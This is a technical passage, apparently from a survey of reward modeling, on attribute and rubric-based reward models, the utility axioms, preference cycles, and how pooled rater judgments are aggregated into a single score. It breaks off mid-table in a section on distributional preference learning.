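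The gains may come partly from the extra data. The joint model was trained on about 20,000 carefully rated responses that the other models were not, and more good data of any kind might have helped. A smaller experiment took both the comparisons and the attribute ratings from one dataset, UltraFeedback. Joint training raised the RewardBench score of a model with 3 billion parameters from 52.9 to 56.4. That comparison is fairer, but both models scored only slightly better than guessing.

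Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. If attributes and overall preference depend on the same features of a response, every attribute rating adds information about the network's shared parameters, which makes the estimate of the overall score more precise. In another theorem, they prove that a response's average attribute score is at least *c* times its overall score minus a constant ε. This guarantee is useful only if ε is small, which the theorem does not show.

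The attribute outputs improved too. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 40,000 comparisons, the RewardBench score of the five attributes' plain average rose from 66.0 to 79.9. That average counts verbosity as a good quality, so good weights would probably have given a higher starting score. Training the two kinds of model separately and averaging their scores did not work as well. In best-of-*n* selection on unfamiliar prompts, the average did worse than the comparison model alone because the attribute model was weaker.

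### Scores from written criteria

Five fixed attributes cannot cover everything that matters in a poem, a legal summary and a piece of code. Many recent systems instead have a language model judge responses against rubrics that can differ for each prompt.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, go further and write new criteria for each pair of responses. Their judge is an ordinary language model with no special training. It follows a general guideline, which they call a meta-rubric, on how to write criteria and which failures are unacceptable. The judge first lists the important differences between the two responses, then writes criteria *c<sub>k</sub>* with weights *w<sub>k</sub>* to suit them. For each criterion it gives a verdict *v<sub>k</sub>* from −2 (the first response is much worse) to 2 (much better). A separate calculation then combines the verdicts:

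$$s=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If the first response is better on accuracy (weight 3, verdict 1), much worse on tone (weight 1, verdict −2) and equal on detail (weight 1, verdict 0), the score is (3 − 2 + 0)/5 = 0.2. A developer can see which criteria produced that score and edit the guideline if those criteria seem wrong.

Jia and colleagues criticise ordinary reward models for compressing many qualities into one opaque score, but their system also gives each response a single number. For reinforcement learning, it compares each response in a group with one member of the group chosen at random, and uses the resulting score, *s*, as the reward. With 16 responses, this takes 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. However, the judge may use different criteria in each comparison, so a response with a score of 0.4 is not necessarily better than one with 0.2.

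The system can also represent trade-offs that a weighted average cannot. Programs check requirements such as a word limit, and developers can make a check mandatory, so that failing it rules out a response however well it does otherwise. In the earlier example, requiring at least 0.4 on both helpfulness and safety would leave only the partial advice.

Human preferences still shape the criteria. Jia and colleagues had a language model propose changes to the general guideline, and kept the versions that produced verdicts agreeing most often with about 2,000 human comparisons. They report better results than leading open reward models on four benchmarks, including *RewardBench 2*. However, the judge they used to test the guidelines has 235 billion parameters and must write out its analysis, so it needs far more computation per response than a reward head.

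### Models that reason before they score

A generative reward model can also discuss several qualities before giving a judgment, without a fixed list of criteria. Early attempts to train one on human explanations did poorly. Wang and colleagues used the raters' written explanations from *HelpSteer2-Preference* to train a model to write an explanation and then name the better response. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a version trained to name the better response without an explanation scored 90.0. The model that only predicted helpfulness scored 93.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that comparing two responses is harder to learn than scoring each one. The training set for comparisons also had fewer than 7,000 examples.

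The next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), was much larger, with 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people, including scientists, programmers and speakers of 13 languages besides English. Each rater gave one overall preference and justified it in one or two sentences. The instructions named specific qualities to consider. Raters of code had to consider comments and coding style, and raters of other languages had to penalise answers in the wrong language. Reward models that output only a score reached 82.4 percent on RM-Bench, a harder successor to RewardBench, and 73.7 percent on JudgeBench, about 10 points above earlier reward models. Generative reward models trained on the same data did better.

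A developer can learn from a generative reward model's written reasoning which qualities it considered, but rarely how much each one counted. If the model writes that one answer is more accurate and the other kinder, then picks the first, there are no weights to inspect or adjust. Developers can control the trade-off only indirectly, through the instructions and training data, and the policy still receives a single number.

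## When one person's preferences fit on a single scale

Developers assume that one score can represent a rater's preferences, whether they combine attributes by formula or let the rater weigh them. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the exact conditions under which this is true of a single person.

### The four axioms

Their conditions concern lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A policy is a lottery over responses because it draws each token at random, so choosing between policies means choosing between lotteries. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average score.

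Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the four axioms, which in plain words are:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
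- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same coin flip between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted.

The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a score *u* whose average ranks every lottery as the person does:

$$u\Big(\sum_i p_i\,y_i\Big)=\sum_i p_i\,u(y_i)$$

The left side is the value of a lottery that gives response *y<sub>i</sub>* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*. The score is unique except for its zero point and unit, just as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

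Suppose a user asks about a drug dose, and the policy can answer correctly, decline, or give a wrong dose. The correct answer scores 1 and the wrong dose scores 0. If a rater is indifferent between a guaranteed refusal and a gamble with a 95 percent chance of the correct answer and a 5 percent chance of the wrong dose, the refusal scores 0.95. A policy that always answers and is right 90 percent of the time averages 0.90, so this rater would prefer that it decline.

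Choices between lotteries can also show how large an improvement is. Bowling and colleagues point out that if a person is indifferent between a coin flip over A and D and a coin flip over B and C, then going from B to A is worth as much to them as going from D to C. The impossibility theorem of Whitfill and Slocum does not rule out such questions, because it covers only choices between responses to the same prompt. But developers rarely ask raters about gambles. The pairwise loss sets the gaps between scores according to how often raters disagree, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not guarantee that those gaps match the ones in *u*.

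Best-of-*n* selection requires less, because a score can put a finite set of responses in order as long as the rater's preferences are complete and transitive. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) constructs such a score by counting, for each response, how many others the rater ranks below it.

The other two axioms are more demanding than they look. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy that gives harmful answers no more than 1 percent of the time. Policy A is never harmful, and policy B is more helpful but harmful 2 percent of the time, so the developer chooses A. Now suppose a third, harmless policy will answer half of all requests, whichever policy the developer chooses for the rest. With B, the overall rate of harm is now 1 percent, so the developer chooses B. Mixing the same policy into both options has reversed the choice, which violates independence.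 Giving harmful answers a very low score comes close to what this developer wants, but it trades harm off against helpfulness instead of limiting how often harm occurs.

Continuity implies that a rater would accept a small enough risk of any bad outcome in exchange for any improvement. For example, a rater who finds one joke slightly better than another would accept some nonzero probability of lethal instructions, perhaps one in a trillion, to get the better joke.

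Ordinary people violate independence too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites the economist Maurice Allais's 1953 paradox. In its usual form, many people prefer a certain million dollars to a lottery with a 10 percent chance of five million, an 89 percent chance of one million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 percent chance of five million to an 11 percent chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89 percent chance of one million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11 percent chance of one million as well.

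### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning often gives rewards at many steps instead of one. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal received over time. It is about which goals a reward can express, while the related "reward is enough" thesis of Silver and colleagues is about where intelligence comes from.

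Bowling and colleagues proved that the hypothesis holds for exactly those preferences that satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. They have also published a version of the theorem for the proof checker Lean. If *t* is one step (an observation and an action) and *h* is everything that follows, the fifth axiom makes it possible to write

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

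Here *r*(*t*) is the reward for the step, and γ(*t*), between 0 and 1, is a discount on what comes later. Putting the same step in front of two histories can shrink the difference in value between them, but it can't reverse their order.

Preferences about conversations easily break this rule. Most people would rather an assistant carry on than apologise for no reason, but they want an apology after a serious mistake. Adding the mistake at the start reverses the preference, so no reward that depends only on the current step can express both preferences.

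A reward model that scores a complete response avoids the problem. Bowling and colleagues note that the four original axioms are enough if the reward for a step can depend on everything before it, because the reward can then be the change in *u* that the step causes. A reward model meets this condition because it reads the whole conversation. The fifth axiom matters again if developers score each step of a long task without showing the reward model the earlier steps.

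### Incomparable goods

Abel and colleagues object mainly to completeness, which allows a person to be indifferent between two options but not to leave them unranked. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Values like justice and happiness may likewise have no common measure.

Philosophers distinguish indifference from incomparability by checking whether a small improvement to one option settles the choice. Suppose a user asks whether to report a friend who stole from a charity. One response argues from justice and the other from mercy, and a rater can't rank them. If the rater is indifferent, fixing a typo in the first response would make the rater prefer it. If the rater still can't rank them after the correction, no scores fit the rater's judgments. Equal scores for the two originals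 would put the corrected response above the one about mercy, and unequal scores would imply a preference that the rater doesn't have.

Preference data do not show this, because a rater who has to choose will pick an answer, and the loss treats that label like any other. This does little harm in best-of-*n* selection, where the user gets one of two defensible answers. It matters more when training sacrifices quality on one prompt for quality on another, because the fitted scores then determine a tradeoff that the rater never endorsed. Abel and colleagues want developers to know which goals reward cannot express and to consider other ways of describing goals, such as constraints, without abandoning reward.

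Chang's point also suggests a partial remedy, which is to tell raters in what respect to compare. Otherwise, a rater may use a different respect for each pair.

### How one rater produces a cycle

Amidei describes an annotator who prefers sentence 1 to sentence 2, and sentence 2 to sentence 3, because of their grammar, but prefers sentence 3 to sentence 1 because sentence 3 is more fluent. Each choice makes sense, but together they form a preference cycle. No scores can match all three choices, because they would need *r*<sub>1</sub> > *r*<sub>2</sub> > *r*<sub>3</sub> > *r*<sub>1</sub>.

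Even a rater who follows one rule throughout can produce a cycle. Suppose the rule is to pick whichever response is better on most of three qualities:

| Response | Correctness | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A rater who always chooses the response that is better on more criteria can have cyclic preferences. This happens if A beats B on correctness and brevity, B beats C on correctness and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. If the rater compares each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so the reward model predicts a 50% chance for choices that the rater makes with certainty. An equally weighted sum of the criteria would also tie the three responses, but it would describe a rater who has no preference among them. *Transitivity in health utility measurement* used the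 same design to look for cycles in people's choices, with options that differed in the risk of immediate death, years of life gained and days with migraine.

Amidei proposes checking annotators' judgments for transitivity but warns that this check suits narrow criteria better than broad ones such as overall quality. A rater judging a broad criterion may reasonably attend to different aspects of different pairs, and most preference datasets record judgments of overall quality.

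### Measured rates of cycles

If a person chose at random between each pair in a set of three options, the choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic. When ties are allowed, 14 of the 27 patterns violate transitivity, so random answers would do so 52 percent of the time.

Only a few studies have measured how often an individual's preferences violate transitivity. *Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008) had six Microsoft employees compare web pages as results for 51 searches and did not allow ties. One of the studies in *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* asked 94 students which of their own motives mattered more and allowed ties.

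Other studies pooled the answers of several people. Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, collected at least three judgments for each pair of web pages, once with ties allowed and once without. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) checked 892 triples of written arguments.

| Study | Whose choices | Items | Violations (% of triples) |
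|---|---|---|---|
| Carterette and colleagues | Individuals | Web pages | Under 1 |
| *Transitivity Violations* | Individuals | Own motives, ties allowed | 4 |
| Hui and Berberich | Pooled | Web pages | 4 |
| Hui and Berberich | Pooled | Web pages, ties allowed | 25 |
| *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* | Pooled | Arguments | 3.8 |

The figure from Carterette and colleagues is the most relevant because it concerns individuals judging text. Each of the six assessors was transitive at least 98 percent of the time, but when one assessor preferred a page, a second agreed only about 76 percent of the time. The method probably made each assessor's choices more consistent, since the winning page stayed on screen for the next comparison, which made it easy to remember and apply the same standard. Chatbot responses may also vary in more ways than search results do.

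Averages can hide unusual people. In the motivation study, about 60 percent of the students never violated transitivity, but the least consistent student violated it in 55 percent of triples, which is no better than chance.

The pooled figures are less informative about individuals, because majority preferences can form cycles even when each person's preferences are consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), which studies these cycles, assumes that each person has a strict and consistent ranking.

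The 25 percent figure also looks worse than it is. Hui and Berberich found that transitivity held for 98 percent of triples with no ties and 90 percent of those with one, but only 32 percent of those with two or more. A single score can explain failures in this last group. If three pages score 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and people notice only gaps above 0.5, they will call both neighbouring pairs equal but prefer the third page to the first.

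Cycle rates for AI judges need to be reported separately, because they don't measure how often human raters contradict themselves. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, but the cycle rates it reports are for three language models, all now old: 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

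### Noise between near-equal responses

A rater with a perfectly consistent scale will still produce some cycles if the choices are noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, three equally good responses form a cycle 25 percent of the time. If the scores are one point apart (0, 1 and 2), the rate falls to 13 percent. It falls to 2.8 percent when they are two points apart and 0.4 percent when they are three points apart.

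*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) proves a general version of this. For *n* items with evenly spaced scores, the expected number of cycles grows in proportion to *n*, while the number of triples grows with *n*³. Nearly all the cycles involve items with close scores. These cycles matter little, because a reward model is right to give near-equal responses near-equal scores.

Noise can easily account for the rates of cycles in human choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated their comparisons after three days made the same choice 68 percent of the time overall. A rater who has an 80 percent chance of picking the better response in each pair would repeat choices at that rate and produce cycles in 16 percent of triples. That is well above the rates for untied human choices in the table, presumably because people are more consistent within one session and many pairs are easy.

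Repeated judgments can separate noise from real cycles. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a cycle among A, B and C is equally likely in either direction, whereas a rater who follows the majority rule above always cycles in the same direction. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, people chose between artworks, brands and gambles, with 15 repetitions of each pair. Most people's choices varied but fitted a probabilistic model of transitive preference. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticise the index of intransitivity in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* because it has no model of how choices vary, and a review, *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce. The evidence suggests that one scale plus noise is a good approximation for most individuals,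 although it comes mostly from choices much simpler than those between two long answers.

### Several orderings in one judge

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) reach a different conclusion, but about language models. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model judged every pair many times, with varied wording and in both orders.

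The test relies on a property of all models that add the same kind of independent noise to a single set of scores. Under any such model, a judge that picks A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time should pick A over C at least 70 percent of the time. The language models broke this rule more often than chance would explain in all four tasks, even with the wording and order held fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

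The proposed explanation is that each model switches between several consistent orderings. If ordering *k* applies with probability π<sub>*k*</sub> and gives item *i* the score θ<sub>*ik*</sub>, then

$$P(i\succ j)=\sum_k \pi_k\Big[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\Big]$$

where α<sub>*k*</sub> is the chance of a random pick. With up to five orderings, this model predicted unseen pairs as well as or better than a single ordering in most cases, and the gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

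Several orderings don't necessarily reflect several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, which is confusion about a fact. Multiple orderings also don't explain every case in which the test rejected a single noisy scale, because in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task the fit still used only one ordering. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors could look like multiple orderings.

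The study includes human choices about the moral dilemmas, and the fit divides them into a group that protects the vulnerable (59 percent), one that protects people of high status (26 percent) and a small remainder. But those choices come from a large crowd, so the split may reflect disagreement between people. A single rater could also switch between orderings, for example by caring more about accuracy in the morning and tone in the afternoon, but testing that would take many repeated choices from the same person.

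### Judgments and wants

The axioms concern what a person wants, but a dataset records only their judgments, which can be mistaken. A rater who wants correct code may choose a failing program because it looks tidier. A rater who always mistakes confidence for accuracy may never produce a cycle, and a reward model can fit that rater's choices perfectly.

Better checking reduces such errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required annotators to use a search engine when checking facts and to have a language model run any code whose correctness was in question, but the annotators made the final judgment. Language models then extended these labels to a much larger set, leaving 26 million pairs for training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss and one output averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion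 parameters, averaged 73.8. Poor labels had apparently limited reward models more than the single score had. However, these benchmarks mostly test whether a model can identify the better response, so they would not detect incomparable responses or cycles.

Judgments also depend on what raters believe about the system they are helping to train. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who expects perfect driving will choose the cliff road, and one who expects mistakes will choose the longer road, even though both want the passengers to arrive quickly and safely.

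In one experiment, some participants watched a video of a self-driving car handling traffic well and others watched a video of it crashing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving, in which one car was faster and the other more cautious. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crash leaned more towards caution than those who had seen good driving (*p* = 0.015). The effect was small, the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, and neither group differed significantly from a third that had seen no video.

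In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues also showed that a labeller's wrong beliefs about how well an agent controls its steps can lead to worse policies. The agent crossed a grid with cliffs, and some versions took random steps. When the agent moved at random half the time, it earned an average of −7.4 if the simulated labeller knew this and −8.5 if the labeller assumed perfect control. When the agent had perfect control, it earned 7.9 with a correct belief and 3.5 if the labeller thought half its steps were random. The correct belief gave the best result at three of the four noise levels.

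The same problem could affect language models. A rater who thinks a model invents citations may prefer an answer without citations, even when the other answer's citations are real. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters how the current policy behaves before they judge. They add that the examples must be representative, because a developer could steer the labels by choosing which examples to show.

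## One score for raters who disagree

Most preference datasets pool many people's judgments, and the reward model gets no information about who gave each label. Suppose 60 percent of raters value response A at 1 and response B at 0, while the other 40 percent value A at 0 and B at 5. If they report these values as ratings, a reward model trained with squared error fits the averages, which are 0.6 for A and 2.0 for B. If they instead compare the two responses and each picks the one they value more, A wins 60 percent of the time, and a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss scores A higher by log 1.5, or about 0.41. The raters' values are the same in both cases, so the developer's choice of labels and loss determines which group's preferred response the policy will favor.

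*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. In its example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need the money.

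Minimizing squared error still recovers each response's average value, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover even the order of those averages from comparisons, no matter how many it has. In the first example, if the 40 percent valued B at 1.2 instead of 5, B's average would fall to 0.48, below A's, but every comparison would come out the same way. Comparisons do give the right order when people's values vary around the average in the same way for every response. The risk of a wrong order is greatest for responses that divide people more than others do, like the grant information.

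### Comparing strengths between people

Averaging ratings assumes that one person's 5 is worth five times another person's 1. The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern do not support this, because they do not fix the unit of each person's scale. If we divide all the values of the 40 percent by five, B's average falls to 0.4 and A wins, but those raters still make the same choices, even between gambles. The choices raters make for themselves therefore cannot show which unit is right.

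Refusing to compare how strongly different people hold their preferences is hard to defend too, since few people doubt that losing the money for college matters more than reading an irrelevant sentence. But a rule that counts strength fully gives more influence to anyone with extreme preferences. If 2 percent of raters valued a hateful answer at 100 and everyone else valued it at 0, its average would be 2.0, as high as B's. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

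In practice, the rating scale limits how strong a preference a rater can express. On a scale from 0 to 4, the largest possible difference between two responses is four points. Standardising each rater's scores goes further by giving everyone the same spread, including people who care little about any of the responses.

### Bradley–Terry scores and the Borda count

Comparisons avoid the problem of units, but they still combine people by a definite rule. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed it for elections in the eighteenth century. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating another response to the same prompt:

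$$\mathrm{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

If raters compare all pairs equally often and each response can have any score, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda counts, which here means their total wins. As shown earlier, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number at the minimum of the loss. Against a fixed set of rivals, the predicted number rises with the score, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and actual wins to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the Borda result to reward models and hidden context.

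Suppose three raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.24 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 | 1.55 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 | 0 |

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* shows that a policy trained on reward scores can fail to produce the response that beats every other by majority vote. In its example, response A beats each rival by three votes to two, but response B gets the highest score, so the policy can learn to produce B instead of A.

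B leads because of C, just as the long answer in the earlier Bradley–Terry example led because of a flawed copy of itself. With only A and B, A would win by three to two. Halpern and colleagues note that such near-duplicates are common in preference data, because a language model tends to write the same few answers in many wordings. The scores then depend partly on how often the model wrote each answer. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026), a suitably reweighted Bradley–Terry loss can prevent this.

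One argument for the Borda count is that B is the better compromise, since every rater puts B first or second, while two of the five put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broad acceptability, and report the classic complaint that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that if raters always pick what they value more, a response's Borda count is its average percentile in the raters' own rankings, so someone who values B at 500 counts no more than someone who values it at 5.

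Many developers collect several judgments per pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that this switches training to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat by majority. In the example, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A now comes first.

Majority labels also hide how divided the raters were. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied a hate-speech dataset with three annotators per post and found that models trained on majority labels were overconfident on the posts where annotators disagreed. The paper hypothesizes that reward models show the same effect. It also notes that with three annotators, a two-to-one split may come from a difference in values or from one person misreading the post.

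### Majority cycles

Majority preferences can form a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle, even when each rater is consistent. If one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. As with a cycle in one rater's choices, no scores can match all three majority preferences, and minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss gives the three responses equal scores.

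*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, which the *Annals of Statistics* has accepted, proves that if no pair is tied, a score can match the majority's choice in every pair if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, the responses can be ranked so that each beats all those below it, and any scores that decrease down the ranking will match the majority's choices.

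The paper also proves that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses *n* grows. With at least three raters,

$$P(\text{cycle})\;\ge\;1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

for some positive constants *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub>. The simplest version assumes that every rater picks a ranking completely at random. Three such raters produce a cycle among three responses 12 times in 216, or 5.6 percent of the time. Ten responses contain 120 sets of three, so the expected number of cyclic triples is already 6.7.

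Real raters do not rank at random, so the paper extends the theorem to the Luce model, in which the Plackett–Luce formula given earlier determines the probability of each ranking and a response's weight is the exponential of its score. This version still assumes that all raters draw from the same distribution. In any pair, the response with the larger weight is more likely to win, so a large enough group would agree on one order, without cycles. The cycles in the theorem come from using small panels of raters and from fitting more and more responses into a fixed range of weights, which leaves many of them nearly tied. The constants therefore depend on the number of raters and on that range. If three responses have scores of 0, 1 and 2, three raters produce a cycle only 1.1 percent of the time.

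Judgments from real groups are far from random. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, used 2,710 groups of five people who had each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic for deliberation. Their results imply that all five people in a group agreed on about a quarter of the pairs of statements, compared with 6 percent if the rankings were random. When ties were not allowed, the pooled choices described earlier formed cycles in about 4 percent of triples, far fewer than coin flips would.

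Even so, a rate of 4 percent would produce about five cyclic triples among ten responses. The theorem's conclusion is therefore believable for large sets of responses, even though its assumptions are not. The conclusion matters less than it may seem to, because a single cycle rules out a perfect match, but a score can still agree with the majority on nearly all pairs. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, propose a graded measure of how far preferences are from fitting a single score. It is the largest error that remains when pairwise preferences are fitted as closely as possible by adding one term for each response. Applied to log-odds, the measure is zero for Bradley–Terry preferences and log 2, or 0.69, for the three-rater cycle. They prove that when the measure is small, methods that use pairwise preferences directly end up close to ordinary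 training on a single score.

Preference cycles persist in a large population only if groups have different priorities, for example if one group cares most about correctness, another about clarity and a third about brevity. Adding more raters would not remove these cycles.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

A rule for combining preferences should at least rank A above B when everyone prefers A. The Borda count satisfies this condition, called Pareto optimality. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that a reward model can violate it when the score must come from a linear head on a fixed network. The result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide class of other convex losses. These losses can also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the scores to reproduce the majority's ranking when there is one and the head can express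 it.

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure using a single rater. Suppose the network describes each response by two numbers, with A at (1, 0), B at (0, 0) and C at (−0.1, 0.1). The rater values the first number at 0.2 and the second at 1, so A is worth 0.2, C 0.08 and B 0. If the head's two weights form a vector of length 1, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at weights of about 1.00 and 0.06. The scores are then 1.00 for A, 0 for B and −0.09 for C, so C falls below B even though the rater prefers C. This happens because two of the three comparisons involve A, which is far from the others, and nearly all the limited weight goes to the first number, which separates A from B and C. With several raters, no explicit limit is necessary, because large score gaps increase the loss when raters disagree, which has a similar effect.

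A more flexible reward model can still contradict a preference that all raters share. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree and for scores from a small network with one hidden layer. Better data can help. If the differences between compared responses have equal length and point evenly in all directions, a linear score respects unanimous preferences under some further assumptions, though it may still contradict the majority's ranking.

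These theorems show that bad cases exist, and Nasipuri and colleagues measured how common they are. They fitted a linear Bradley–Terry score to the rankings from samples of 500 groups, using fixed text embeddings. The score reversed 2.2 percent of the unanimous preferences and 22.7 percent of the other majority preferences, or 17.5 percent overall. Their method, which directly penalises reversals, cut the overall rate to 1.4 percent. They counted reversals on the rankings used for fitting, so the figures don't show which method would do better on new statements. Training a real reward model also adjusts the whole network, which gives it more freedom than a linear score on fixed embeddings.

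Ge and colleagues propose another remedy, a version of the Copeland rule. It fills the ranking from the top. Each position goes to the response that beats the most others in pairwise majority votes, among those that a linear head can place there without overruling a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both conditions, but only if a linear head could reproduce every rater's own ranking.

### How much average value comparisons can lose

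A policy can respect unanimous preferences and still be bad for people on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss as distortion, which they define as the average value of the best possible policy divided by that of the trained policy, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means users may get only half the value they could have had.

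They assume that each person values responses between 0 and 1 and compares them with Bradley–Terry noise:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\eta\,(u_A-u_B)\big)$$

Here *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub> are the person's own values, and η measures how reliably people pick what they value more. As noted earlier, this kind of noise carries some information about how strong a preference is. Take the opening example with all values divided by five, so that the majority values A at 0.2 and the minority values B at 1. With η at 5, the majority picks A only 73 percent of the time, while the minority picks B 99 percent of the time. A then wins 44 percent of all comparisons, and the fitted score correctly ranks B higher. With η at 10, A wins 53 percent and ranks higher, although B is worth 3.3 times as much on average. More reliable raters make the result worse because their choices reflect less of the difference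 between strong and weak preferences.

If each person gives one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

The minimum distortion is 1.08 for η = 1, 2.5 for η = 5 and 5.0 for η = 10. For large η, standard training on a Bradley–Terry reward model has at least about twice the minimum distortion, and with a limit on KL divergence its distortion can grow exponentially in η. If the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently, no bound in terms of η holds. Nash learning, which trains on pairwise preferences without a single score, reaches the minimum as η grows, with or without the KL limit.

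The bounds describe the worst-case population, so they don't predict how an actual chatbot would perform. They do show that a single comparison from each of many anonymous people is not enough to reveal any one person's values. Under this noise model, that would require many comparisons from the same person, which the data lack.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

One remedy is to have the reward model report disagreement instead of averaging it away. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version the head outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation *s* for each response, which describe how its value varies with the hidden context. If a rater chose A over B, the loss is

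$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

If A's mean score is 1 higher than B's, the predicted chance of choosing A is 76 percent when both standard deviations are 1, and almost 100 percent when both are 0.2. A second version outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced score levels.

They tested both on HH-RLHF, where raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model received no label for which standard applied, so the standard was hidden context. In the mean-and-variance version, the response itself explained 89 percent of the variation in value when the model trained on the helpfulness half, 77 percent when it trained on the harmlessness half, and only 53 percent when it trained on both. The drop revealed the conflict between the two standards.

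The next test used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4 percent of these prompts. For a model trained only on harmlessness data, the figure was 3.7 percent, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. The following models were all trained on both kinds of data. "Low quantile" means ranking each response by the score it would exceed 99 percent of the time.

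| Reward model | Harmful answer preferred (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1 | 68.2 |
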